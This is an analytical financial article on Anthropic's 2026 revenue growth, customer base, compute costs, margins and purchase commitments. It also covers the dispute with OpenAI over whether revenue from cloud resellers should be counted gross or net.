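The growth came from a widening group of companies. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, can see which AI companies its business customers pay. Axios reported that one in five of those customers paid Anthropic in February 2026, up from one in 25 a year earlier. In April, more of them paid Anthropic than OpenAI for the first time, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

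Anthropic's run rate grew about tenfold over the year to February. If Ramp's customers are typical, the number of paying businesses grew fivefold and the average business doubled its spending. They may not be typical, since a company that picks Ramp is probably quicker than most to adopt new software.

The number of customers paying at an annual rate of more than $1 million doubled from about 500 in February to over 1,000 in April. Over roughly the same two months, Anthropic's run rate rose from $14 billion to $30 billion. VentureBeat names Uber and Netflix among the new corporate customers. Rijo reports from the prospectus that more than 1,900 customers were above $1 million by September 30, and about 250 were above $10 million.

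The September count uses a stricter test than the earlier ones. In the spring, customers qualified if their current spending annualized to at least $1 million. The prospectus counts only those that brought in at least $1 million over the previous twelve months. A company that began spending $200,000 a month in July would have passed the first test, at $2.4 million a year, but would have paid only $600,000 by the end of September. Measured by the same test, the increase since April is therefore larger than the difference between the two counts.

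The number of customers spending more than $100,000 rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 in a year. According to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026), the later figure includes both organizations and "prosumers", individuals who use Claude professionally. These customers brought in $26.1 billion over twelve months, or 74% of revenue. The other 26% came from about 40 million smaller customers, who paid an average of roughly $230 each.

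Half of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies by revenue, pays Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). In the third quarter, Anthropic's bills made up less than 0.1% of those companies' total expenses. Optimistic investors take this as a sign of how much more the companies could spend. It also means that most of them could double or end their spending on Claude without much disruption to their budgets.

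### Net revenue retention of 900%

Much of the growth came from customers that Anthropic already had. The prospectus gives the company's net revenue retention as approximately 900% on September 30, 2026. Investors in software companies follow this measure closely because it reflects whether a company keeps its customers and gets them to spend more, as McLaughlin, in *The Rise of ‘Retention Rates,’ the Software Metric Investors Are Obsessing Over*, explains. In its usual form it is

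**net revenue retention = what last year's customers spend now ÷ what they spent a year ago**

This measure counts customers who left as spending nothing and excludes customers who joined during the year. A company scores 100% if its customers from a year ago spend the same amount in total now as they did then, and 900% if they spend nine times as much.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, 12.3 times the $1.38 billion of a year earlier. If last year's customers spent nine times as much, they would have accounted for $12.4 billion, or 73% of the total. New customers would have brought in the remaining $4.5 billion, more than three times the company's total revenue in the same quarter of 2025.

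This calculation depends on how Anthropic defines the measure, and Sacra reports the 900% without a definition. Some companies compare full years instead of quarters, but that would matter little here, because last year's customers would still account for 67% to 75% of revenue over the latest twelve months. Other companies include only customers above a certain size. If Anthropic does that, the 900% covers only its larger customers, and the share of revenue from existing customers would be lower. Three-quarters is a reasonable estimate only if the measure covers all customers.

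The retention figure surprised analysts. PitchBook (2026) had estimated in June that retention was between 140% and 170%, and called the lower figure conservative. At 140%, last year's customers would have spent only $1.9 billion in the third quarter, and Anthropic would have needed about $15 billion from new customers.

Retention was so high partly because many customers had barely started using Claude a year earlier. A company that spent $10,000 on a trial in the summer of 2025 and $90,000 after giving Claude to one department would have a retention rate of 900%. Anthropic already had more than 300,000 business customers by December 2025, according to Kahn, so many of the 11,900 now spending over $100,000 were probably small accounts that grew. Retention can't stay at 900% for another year, because today's customers would have to spend over $150 billion in a single quarter.

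### The largest buyers

In 2025 Anthropic depended heavily on two customers, each of which accounted for 12% of its revenue, or about $550 million, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI (2026), which cited Reuters' account of the prospectus. The dependence was even greater in the middle of the year, when Anthropic's top two customers provided about $1.2 billion, or 30%, of its run rate of about $4 billion, according to The Information.

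The prospectus doesn't name the two customers. Some investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, coding tools that offer Claude alongside rival models. The guess is unconfirmed but plausible, because both tools pay Anthropic for tokens each time a user picks Claude. Cursor relied on Claude so much that its maker, Anysphere, partly blamed Anthropic for a price increase that angered users in June 2025.

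If the guess is right, coding accounted for at least a third of Anthropic's run rate in the summer of 2025, with about $1.2 billion coming through the two tools and another $500 million through Claude Code.

Such customers also compete with Anthropic. Claude Code does much the same job as Cursor, and Cursor has since built its own model, Composer 2.5, on a cheaper Chinese one. Sacra mentions a similar conflict with Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts and moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a product for lawyers.

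Anthropic's sales have become less concentrated since then. No customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The five largest together accounted for about 25%, and in the third quarter for 21%. (These figures must count the companies that use Claude and not the cloud companies that resell it, because nearly half of first-half sales went through just three of those.)

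The largest accounts still increased their spending. The top five paid about $8.3 billion in nine months, an average of $1.7 billion each, which was three times what each of the two biggest had paid in all of 2025. Their share of revenue fell because other customers' spending grew faster.

The top five customers spent roughly $4.8 billion in the first half of 2026, going by their nine-month total minus the third quarter. Anthropic's revenue in that half was $15.1 billion higher than a year earlier, so even if the five had spent nothing in early 2025, they would account for less than a third of the increase.

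Some of the remaining customers were probably rivals copying Claude. Fried reports that some outside experts think much of the revenue from rule-breaking customers comes from distillation, which means querying a model a huge number of times and training another model on its answers. All rule-breaking customers paid a total of between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

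Kahn reports that Anthropic has been offering companies cheaper tokens in exchange for multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum payment. Contracted revenue still to come rose 28%, from $10.8 billion at the end of June to $13.8 billion at the end of September. That was slower than the growth in booked revenue, which rose 47% in the same quarter.

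## Computing capacity as the limit and the main cost

Anthropic rents the chips that produce Claude's tokens, and it can't sell more tokens than those chips can produce. Its revenue over any period is the product of three factors:

**revenue = compute × share of compute that serves customers × revenue per unit of serving compute**

The industry often measures compute in megawatts, the electric power that a data center draws. Suppose a company rents 1,000 megawatts of chips, serves customers with 40% of them and trains new models on the rest. If each megawatt used to serve customers earns $50 million a year, revenue is 1,000 × 0.4 × $50 million, or $20 billion. At $12 million per megawatt, the rent for all 1,000 is $12 billion. Both rates are realistic for Anthropic, though $50 million is the high end. Tunguz, in *Revenue per megawatt*, quotes Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis,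 who puts the cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and Anthropic's revenue at up to $50 million.

Compute is the slowest of the three to change, because data centers take years to plan and build. The capacity that Anthropic ordered from Google and Broadcom in April 2026 starts to arrive in 2027. Renting a finished data center is faster, but few large ones are empty.

The share of computing capacity that serves customers can change quickly, since many of the same chips can be used for both research and serving customers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic spent years building to assign work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. But the share can't go above 100%, and moving chips from research to serving customers delays the next model.

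Revenue per unit of serving compute has no fixed ceiling. It rises when Anthropic charges more, when fewer chips sit idle or when better software gets more tokens out of the same chip. Nishball, Patel and Cheang wrote in *AI value capture* (May 2026) that software and hardware improvements had sharply cut the cost of producing tokens, while agents had made each token more valuable. Revenue per unit of compute can also fall when Anthropic charges less, and the company estimates that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026.

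### Which factor produced the growth

Anthropic's compute expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Kahn reports that serving tokens to customers cost $2.4 billion in the same half-year, up 135%, which implies about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025. These figures are enough to fill in the formula if compute is measured in dollars of expense.

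| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute expense | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8 |
| Share that served customers | 44% | 27% | 0.6 |
| Revenue per dollar of serving compute | $1.14 | $6.79 | 6.0 |
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14.0 |

On these figures, Anthropic used a smaller share of its compute to serve customers in 2026 than in 2025, but sold 14 times as much. The increase in revenue per dollar spent on serving compute contributed most to this growth.

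The split between serving and research is less certain than the totals. Kahn also reports $9.7 billion of research compute, which is more than Anthropic's entire compute expense for the period, so that figure probably includes other research costs such as salaries. The $2.4 billion may leave out some serving costs, such as those for free users. Revenue per dollar of all compute, which does not depend on this split, rose from $0.50 to $1.82, a factor of 3.7.

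### Why tenfold growth looked doubtful

At the start of 2026 there was a good argument against expecting Anthropic's revenue to grow tenfold again that year. Its compute was going to grow much less than that. In earlier years, the argument went, the company had made up much of the difference by moving compute from research to customers, which it couldn't do forever. The rest would have to come from higher revenue per unit of compute, in effect from charging customers more for the same computation. Another tenfold rise in 2027 would be even harder. If compute roughly tripled that year, revenue per unit of compute would have to more than triple.

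Then Anthropic's run rate tripled in a single quarter. The table shows what happened to compute around that time. (The figures for individual quarters come from subtracting shorter periods from longer ones, and the fourth quarter of 2025 is missing because the coverage of the prospectus doesn't give its compute expense.)

| Quarter | Compute expense | Booked revenue | Revenue per dollar of compute |
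|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $2.0 billion | $1.4 billion | $0.68 |
| January–March 2026 | $3.4 billion | $4.7 billion | $1.40 |
| April–June 2026 | $5.6 billion | $11.6 billion | $2.08 |
| July–September 2026 | $9.9 billion | $17.0 billion | $1.72 |

The argument was right that revenue per unit of compute would have to rise, but this was not a serious obstacle. Revenue per dollar of compute doubled within two quarters and rose by another half in the next. The argument's weakness was the assumption that higher revenue per unit meant higher prices. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that revenue grew faster than the cost of capacity it had already committed to. A half-empty data center costs about as much to rent as a full one, so new customers can raise revenue per dollar of compute without anyone paying more per token.

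Using chips more fully raises revenue per dollar of compute only until the chips reach capacity. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, compute expense grew by a factor of 4.8, while revenue per dollar of compute grew by a factor of only 2.5. The argument that compute limits growth is therefore stronger for 2027. If compute triples again, tenfold revenue growth would require about $5.70 of revenue per dollar of compute, compared with $2.08 in Anthropic's best quarter so far.

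### Estimates of the gross margin

Gross margin is the percentage of revenue that remains after the direct cost of serving customers. It excludes the cost of training new models. Outside estimates of Anthropic's gross margin differ widely, but all show a large improvement.

Tunguz puts the margin at −94% in 2024, when Anthropic spent $1.94 on compute for every dollar of revenue, and at 40–50% in 2025. According to the economist DeLong, who reconstructed SemiAnalysis's reasoning, the firm estimated that the margin on serving tokens rose from about 38% to over 70% within a year. Kahn's figures imply a margin of 12% for the first half of 2025 and 85% for the first half of 2026.

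PitchBook's *The S-1 expected to price AI* (2026) estimates a much lower gross margin for the second quarter of 2026, about 44%. That now looks too low, because all of Anthropic's compute that quarter, including compute for research and training new models, cost 48% of revenue, which left 52%. The estimate could be right only if Anthropic had large direct costs besides compute, such as the cut that cloud companies take for reselling Claude.

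A margin above 70% in mid-2026 fits the accounts best, because it explains how Anthropic could use most of its compute for research and still come close to breaking even.

### The shortage in spring 2026

Dario Amodei explained the risk of running short at the DealBook Summit, a business conference, in December 2025. Anthropic has to order compute years before it knows how much revenue it will bring in. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Amodei said the company plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile, in which growth is lower than in about nine-tenths of the outcomes it considers possible. A company that buys compute for such a scenario will usually have too few chips.

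In early 2026 Anthropic had far too little computing capacity. Amodei told the company's developer conference on May 6 that it had planned for tenfold growth, but revenue and usage had grown 80-fold in the first quarter on an annualized basis (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*). "That is the reason we have had difficulties with compute," he said.

An annualized factor assumes four quarters at the same pace, so the growth in one quarter is its fourth root:

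**80^(1/4) ≈ 3.0  and  10^(1/4) ≈ 1.8**

Anthropic's revenue run rate roughly tripled in three months, when its plan allowed for growth of about 80%. Under the plan, it would have grown from $9 billion to about $16 billion at the end of March. It passed $30 billion in the first week of April.

Customers noticed the shortage mainly through usage limits. Claude subscriptions limit use in each five-hour period, and Anthropic lowered that limit at busy times of day for its individual Pro and Max plans. Claude Code users complained that the limits were getting stricter, and some wrote on social media that they were canceling. Such limits protect revenue in the short run because a subscriber who uses Claude twice as much pays the same monthly price, while the chips could instead serve a company that pays for every token.

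Some users complained that spring that Claude Code had become worse at its work, rather than about compute. Anthropic could not reproduce the problem at first, but in late April it admitted that three bugs had affected Claude Code since March 4.

Anthropic's large new supply agreements couldn't help right away. The one with Google and Broadcom covers about five gigawatts (5,000 megawatts), and another with Amazon covers up to five more, but data centers of that size take years to fill. For capacity it could use sooner, Anthropic turned to Elon Musk, who had called the company "misanthropic and evil". In February, Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, had acquired xAI, his AI company and a rival of Anthropic. In the week of the conference, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's data center in Memphis, with 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts of power, and expected to have access within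 the month. It then doubled the five-hour limits for Claude Code on its paid plans and ended the peak-hour reductions for Pro and Max.

An analyst told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the deal might bring SpaceX $3 billion to $4 billion a year, about what 300 megawatts would cost at Patel's prices. But SpaceX disclosed later in May that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, for capacity at Colossus and a second site, according to InterCapital. Further deals followed until October. Once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, almost as much as it was spending on all of its compute in the third quarter.

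### Profits and losses in 2026

Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, with losses in the quarters before and after. Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, including research. Rijo reports an operating loss of $693 million for the first half and a profit of $974 million for the second quarter, so the first quarter's loss was $1.667 billion.

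| 2026 | Revenue | Compute expense | Other operating expenses | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $3.0 billion | −$1.67 billion |
| April–June | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $5.0 billion | +$0.97 billion |
| July–September | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $7.7 billion | −$0.57 billion |

One of the two main causes Anthropic gives for its third-quarter loss is the $5.0 billion of compute it rented under short-term commitments, which it says costs "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. The prospectus doesn't name the supplier. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that SpaceX received $5.028 billion that quarter from an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. Because the two amounts nearly match, most of the short-term compute probably came from SpaceX.

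The expensive chips raised compute spending from 48 cents of every dollar of revenue in the second quarter to 58 cents in the third. If it had stayed at 48 cents, Anthropic would have spent about $1.7 billion less on compute and made an operating profit of roughly $1.1 billion.

The other item is a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity. The charge is non-cash, so Anthropic presumably gives shares instead of money. Without the charge, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, even with the expensive compute.

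Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating margin, which excludes charitable gifts and employees' pay in shares. Nolan reports that it fell from 19% to 15%. Adjusted profit still rose slightly, from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion, because revenue grew. Pay in shares is a cost to shareholders because it reduces each one's part of the company, so the adjusted figure overstates profit. It is more useful for comparing quarters, because the donation program explains little of the drop.

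The third-quarter figures also make a chip shortage an unlikely explanation for the summer slowdown. Compute expense rose 77% while revenue rose 47%. Some of the extra spending went to higher prices for the same computing power, and some of the new chips may have been used to train models. Still, although demand had outgrown compute in the spring, compute was growing faster than sales by late summer.

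The net loss was far larger than the operating loss, at $23.3 billion in the third quarter and $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026. More than 90% of each amount came from revaluing convertible notes and similar financing. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion to a company worth $100 billion and can exchange the note for 1% of its shares. If the company's value rises to $300 billion, the note is worth $3 billion, and the company has to record the extra $2 billion as a loss. The company hasn't paid anyone that $2 billion, and it won't have to if the investor takes the shares.

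The loss therefore grew because Anthropic became more valuable. Mowshowitz argues that the loss should be ignored, since investors have in practice already exchanged the notes. Cash flow supports that view. Anthropic's operations generated a net $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, after using $2 billion in the same months of 2025.

### Commitments of $900.9 billion

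Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and the buildings and equipment that support it. Articles from late October give lower totals, such as Forlini's $542 billion to $567 billion, because the first version of the prospectus left the total blank. The November 10 amendment includes the total and a rough schedule of the costs.

| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
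|---|---|---|
| October 2026–September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027–December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031–2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

The low average after 2030 doesn't mean that Anthropic expects to need less compute then. It has simply not ordered most of it yet.

In the third quarter, Anthropic's costs other than compute and the donation charge were about a third of revenue. If that continues, Anthropic can spend up to two-thirds of revenue on compute without making an operating loss, so revenue must be at least 1.5 times compute costs. By this rough calculation, covering these bills would require revenue of about $106 billion in the year to September 2027 and about $176 billion a year from then until the end of 2030. To earn as much per dollar of compute as in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic would need around $244 billion a year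 in the later period. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, also concludes that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion in October 2026 and would have to slightly more than double for the company to break even in the later period. That is a modest increase compared with its ninefold growth in the first ten months of 2026, but Anthropic will surely order more compute, which will raise the revenue it needs to break even.

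If sales stopped growing instead, Anthropic would, under the same assumptions, have an operating loss of about $17 billion in the year to September 2027 and more than $60 billion each year after that. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit on September 30, so it could last until about late 2029 without raising more money or getting out of any contracts. Customers could leave much sooner. Anthropic's $13.8 billion of contracted revenue covered less than a fifth of its compute bill for the following twelve months. Kahn reports that the company wrote in its prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

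How much of its computing commitments Anthropic could escape depends on the contract. The firmest contracts are with the three big cloud companies. Anthropic must pay at least $44.9 billion to Microsoft, $110.0 billion to Amazon and $121.3 billion to Google, even if it leaves capacity idle, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Zinner explains that Anthropic can end these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the breach, except for parts of the Microsoft deal that cover undelivered capacity.

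The SpaceX contracts are much easier to cancel. They could cost up to $120.5 billion by 2029, but after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can end them on 90 days' notice. If demand weakened, Anthropic could drop its most expensive large supplier within months. SpaceX could take the chips back just as quickly, perhaps for its own AI models.

Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity through a program called Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide the buildings and power and Anthropic leases the chips. But some of its future supply is uncertain, because about $213.8 billion of its commitments can be canceled or depend on conditions, such as whether a supplier can borrow enough to build. Only $4.3 billion of that falls in the year to September 2027. One agreement, with the cloud company Lambda, includes $34.9 billion that lapses if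 Lambda can't secure a lease on its building. Anthropic wouldn't have to pay for capacity that never arrived, but it would have to find the chips elsewhere, probably at short-term prices.

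## Sales through cloud companies and the dispute over what to count

The cloud companies that rent chips to Anthropic also sell Claude to their own customers. A bank that already keeps its data with Amazon can turn on Claude in Bedrock, Amazon's catalog of AI models, and pay for tokens through its usual Amazon bill. Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry offer Claude in much the same way. Buying this way saves the bank from negotiating with a new supplier, which can take a large company months.

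Anthropic says it sets the price of these sales and is responsible for the service. The cloud company collects the payment and keeps a fee. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, an article by 龙 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, summarizes what Reuters found about the fee in a draft of the prospectus in September 2026. Sales through Amazon and Google came to about $2.16 billion in 2025, and Reuters calculated that the two companies received about $351 million of that, or 16%. They were also collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic at the end of the year.

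Cloud companies handled 11% of Anthropic's sales in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), the share was 48% in the first half of 2026, which works out to about $7.8 billion.

Fried points out that the cloud companies also earn money from Claude by supplying compute. By Kahn's figures, Anthropic spent about 15% of its revenue on serving tokens in the first half of 2026. So if a customer spends $100 on Claude through Amazon, Amazon keeps about $16 as its fee, and Anthropic spends roughly $15 on chips, which may also be Amazon's. That leaves Anthropic about $69 for research, salaries and everything else.

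Anthropic argues in the draft that the cloud companies' sales forces give it a reach that no single organization could easily match. It also admits to a conflict of interest, because the cloud companies compete with it in AI and can see its prices and contract terms. This could affect how much compute they give Anthropic and how hard they promote Claude.

### What happens to $100 in the accounts

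Because Anthropic reports gross revenue, it records the cloud company's fee as an expense, under "sales, marketing and partner" costs. Under net accounting, it would leave the fee out of both revenue and expenses.

| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $100 | $100 |
| Anthropic's revenue | $100 | $84 |
| Fee recorded as an expense | $16 | – |
| Left for other costs and profit | $84 | $84 |

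Profit is the same under both methods, but gross accounting shows higher revenue and so a slightly lower profit margin. If Anthropic's other costs on this sale were $74, it would make $10, which is 10% of gross revenue and 12% of net revenue.

US accounting rules determine which method a company must use. A seller records the full price as revenue if it is the principal, meaning that it controls the product before the customer gets it. If it only arranges for someone else to provide the product, it is an agent and records just its commission. The classification depends partly on who is responsible for delivering the product, who sets the price and who loses money if the stock doesn't sell. A supermarket is the principal when it sells milk, while a travel website that books a $100 hotel room is usually an agent and records perhaps $15.

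Anthropic considers itself the principal because it sets Claude's price and is responsible for delivering the service. OpenAI, by contrast, treats Microsoft as the principal in sales through Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and records only its own cut, about 20 cents of each dollar, according to Futurum Group.

Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that neither approach is necessarily wrong (*Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, 2026). She said "two companies with the same business model" can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and on the case they make to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator.

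Microsoft runs OpenAI's models itself and sells them as its own service, so its 80 cents must cover the computing. Amazon's 16 cents are a fee for selling Claude, and Anthropic pays for the computing separately. Anthropic therefore has a better claim to be the principal in its cloud sales than OpenAI would have on Azure.

### OpenAI's $8 billion objection

On April 12, 2026, six days after Anthropic announced its $30 billion run rate, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, sent staff a memo, which The Verge published. *Amazon to acquire satellite company Globalstar*, a business news roundup, quotes her as writing that Anthropic's "stated run rate is inflated" because the company was "grossing up rev share with Amazon and Google". OpenAI estimated that this overstated the run rate by about $8 billion.

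The memo was also a sales document. Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026) reports that Dresser used it to accuse Anthropic of building its story on fear and restriction. The technology site Gizmodo noted that subtracting $8 billion from Anthropic's $30 billion would leave $22 billion, just behind OpenAI's roughly $24 billion.

Reuters reported in June that OpenAI had repeated the accusation to investors. Anthropic replied that it follows established accounting standards and records gross revenue because it is the principal in these sales.

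Dresser was right that Anthropic's method gives a higher number than OpenAI's would. But the figures in the prospectus don't support $8 billion. Net revenue depends on how much Anthropic sells through cloud companies and what share of those sales they keep:

**net revenue = gross revenue × (1 − cloud share of sales × share that cloud companies keep)**

If 48% of the $30 billion came through cloud companies, those sales were running at $14.4 billion a year. At 16 cents per dollar, the fees come to $2.3 billion, or 7.7% of the total. This is consistent with what Axios heard in September from a person familiar with Anthropic's finances, who said net reporting would lower its revenue by 6–10%. For the fees to reach $8 billion, the cloud companies would have to keep 56 cents of every dollar they sold.

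OpenAI may have calculated the deduction in its memo by assuming that Anthropic's deals resembled its own, though this is a guess. If cloud companies had handled a third of Anthropic's sales and kept 80% of that revenue, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models, the deduction would be exactly $8 billion. A third is close to the cloud share in 2024, and the 2025 figures were not yet public at the time of the memo.

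### Which company was ahead

The table shows Anthropic's April run rate recalculated with different fees, assuming that 48% of sales went through cloud companies. OpenAI's run rate was about $24–25 billion at the time.

| Share that cloud companies keep | Deduction | Anthropic's net run rate | Compared with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (gross method) | – | $30.0 billion | $5–6 billion ahead |
| 16% (the 2025 average) | $2.3 billion | $27.7 billion | about $3–4 billion ahead |
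| 25% | $3.6 billion | $26.4 billion | about $1–2 billion ahead |
| 35% | $5.0 billion | $25.0 billion | level if OpenAI was at $25 billion |
| 42% | $6.0 billion | $24.0 billion | level if OpenAI was at $24 billion |
| 56% (needed for OpenAI's claim) | $8.1 billion | $21.9 billion | about $2–3 billion behind |
| 80% (Microsoft's share of OpenAI sales) | $11.5 billion | $18.5 billion | about $6 billion behind |

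If we count only the money that reached each company, Anthropic was probably ahead by about $3 billion in April. The order would change if the cloud companies kept somewhere between 35% and 42% of the sales they handle, more than twice what they kept in 2025.

Counting both companies' sales gross could give a different answer. If OpenAI receives 20 cents per dollar of Azure sales, each $1 billion it records from Microsoft represents $5 billion of customer spending. OpenAI's gross run rate would have matched Anthropic's if $1.25–1.5 billion of its recorded run rate came from those sales. That amount is plausible, so Anthropic's lead in customer spending was much less certain than its lead in what the companies themselves took in.

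By late summer Anthropic's lead was much larger. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman told staff in August that the company's run rate had reached $40 billion, according to Axios, while Anthropic had passed $65 billion at the end of July. Subtracting 6–10% from Anthropic's figure still leaves it $19–21 billion ahead. Counting OpenAI's sales gross would close the gap only if the company received more than $6 billion a year from Azure sales, which would mean that Azure customers were spending over $31 billion a year on its models.

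Even the harshest conversion only brings Anthropic's revenue down to about the level of OpenAI's. If Anthropic recorded 20 cents per dollar of cloud sales, as OpenAI does on Azure, its $65 billion would shrink to about $40 billion, and its $81 billion on October 31 would shrink to about $50 billion. OpenAI would have had to grow by a quarter since August to match the $50 billion, which is quite possible given that it grew from about $25 billion to $40 billion between the end of March and August. But the conversion is unfair to Anthropic because it removes money that Anthropic receives and uses to pay for computing.

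With the fee at 16%, Anthropic's October run rate comes to about $75 billion net. OpenAI would have had to nearly double its sales in under three months to reach that.

### The effect on growth rates

Counting revenue as gross or net changes the size of Anthropic's revenue much more than its growth rate. If the share of sales made through cloud companies and the fee they charge stay the same, net revenue is a fixed percentage of gross revenue, so both grow at the same rate. Net revenue grows more slowly than gross only if that share or the fee rises.

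The share of Anthropic's sales made through cloud companies rose a lot in 2024 and 2025, but barely rose after that. The table shows the growth factors under three methods. The first two rows use booked revenue, and the last uses the run rate.

| Period | Cloud share of sales | Gross | Net, 16% fee | Net, 80% fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | 11% to 32% | 9.4 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 2024 to 2025 | 32% to 47% | 11.9 | 11.6 | 10.0 |
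| End of 2025 to April 2026 | 47% to 48% | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The growth from $9 billion to $30 billion is a factor of about 3.3 under any of these methods. The cloud shares are averages for 2025 and for the first half of 2026, so the shares on the exact dates may have been slightly different. With a 16% fee, that can't change the result much. Even if every sale in April had gone through a cloud company, the factor would only drop to 3.0.

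A higher fee would have a similar effect. PitchBook warned in June that a customer who renews at the same gross price can bring in less net revenue if the cloud company takes a larger cut. If the average fee had risen from 16% to 25% between December and April, net revenue would have grown by a factor of 3.2, about 5% lower than the factor for gross revenue.

### Whether investors' money comes back as revenue

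Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's investors, suppliers and resellers. Skeptics suspect that some of Anthropic's revenue is its investors' own money circulating among the companies. One way to test this is to trace each payment and see which company counts it as revenue.

When Anthropic pays Amazon or Google for compute, the payment is an expense for Anthropic and revenue for them. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $7.33 billion in 2025, while its revenue was $4.6 billion, so investors' money must have covered part of the bill. Some of the money Amazon and Google invested therefore returned to them, but it raised their sales, not Anthropic's.

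This matters more to Amazon's shareholders. Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by October 2026, according to EconoTimes. Amazon's cloud division had $46 billion of revenue in the third quarter. Ehsan writes that it is hard to tell how much of the cloud demand at Amazon and Google would exist without their investments.

Excluding short-term capacity, most of which probably came from SpaceX, Anthropic's compute expense that quarter was about $4.9 billion. If Amazon had supplied all of that, Anthropic's spending would have made up about 11% of revenue at Amazon's cloud division. The true share must be lower, because Google and Microsoft also supply Anthropic.

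Amazon's profits have also benefited from the rising value of its stake in Anthropic, which Fortune (2026) put at about $74 billion on paper in April. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded a $16.8 billion gain on the stake in the first quarter. Ehsan reports another gain of $53.4 billion in the second quarter, mostly from Anthropic. These gains involved no cash and are not part of Anthropic's revenue.

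If Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have invested in Anthropic, were buying large amounts of Claude for their own staff and products, their spending would inflate Anthropic's revenue. PitchBook estimated in June that revenue related to Amazon and Google might be 15–30% of the total. It suggested that Anthropic's "real" run rate could be $25–35 billion instead of $47 billion after removing that revenue and converting the rest to net revenue.

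The prospectus has since narrowed that range. No customer exceeded 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so Amazon and Google's purchases for their own use made up at most 20% of revenue. The top five customers accounted for 25%, so all three cloud companies together can't have bought more than that. Their actual share was probably much smaller, since the top five likely include large customers from other industries.

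Revenue from start-ups that depend on venture capital is harder to measure. Suppose a start-up builds a coding tool on Claude, collects $80 from its users and pays Anthropic $100 for the tokens. The other $20 comes from the start-up's investors and will stop when they lose patience. If start-ups like this one bought 30% of all Claude tokens, 6% of Anthropic's revenue would depend on venture capital. Nobody has published the real percentages.

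Anthropic's bank balance looks like strong evidence against the circular-money theory. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141.1 billion by June 30, 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic "has spent very little money" and adds that it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

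The balance rules out one version of the theory, in which Anthropic was still using up investors' money in 2026 to pay for its growth, but it can't rule out a round trip. If Amazon invested $1 billion, Anthropic spent it on Amazon's chips, and Amazon then bought $1 billion of Claude, Anthropic would have $1 billion of revenue and still have $1 billion in the bank. The limits on how much any one customer bought are better evidence against a round trip.

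PitchBook answered the skeptics by pointing to Anthropic's growing number of large customers, including eight of the ten largest US companies. "Related-party accounting does not produce those kinds of adoption metrics," it wrote. Sacra cites the consulting firm Deloitte as an example, which has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees.

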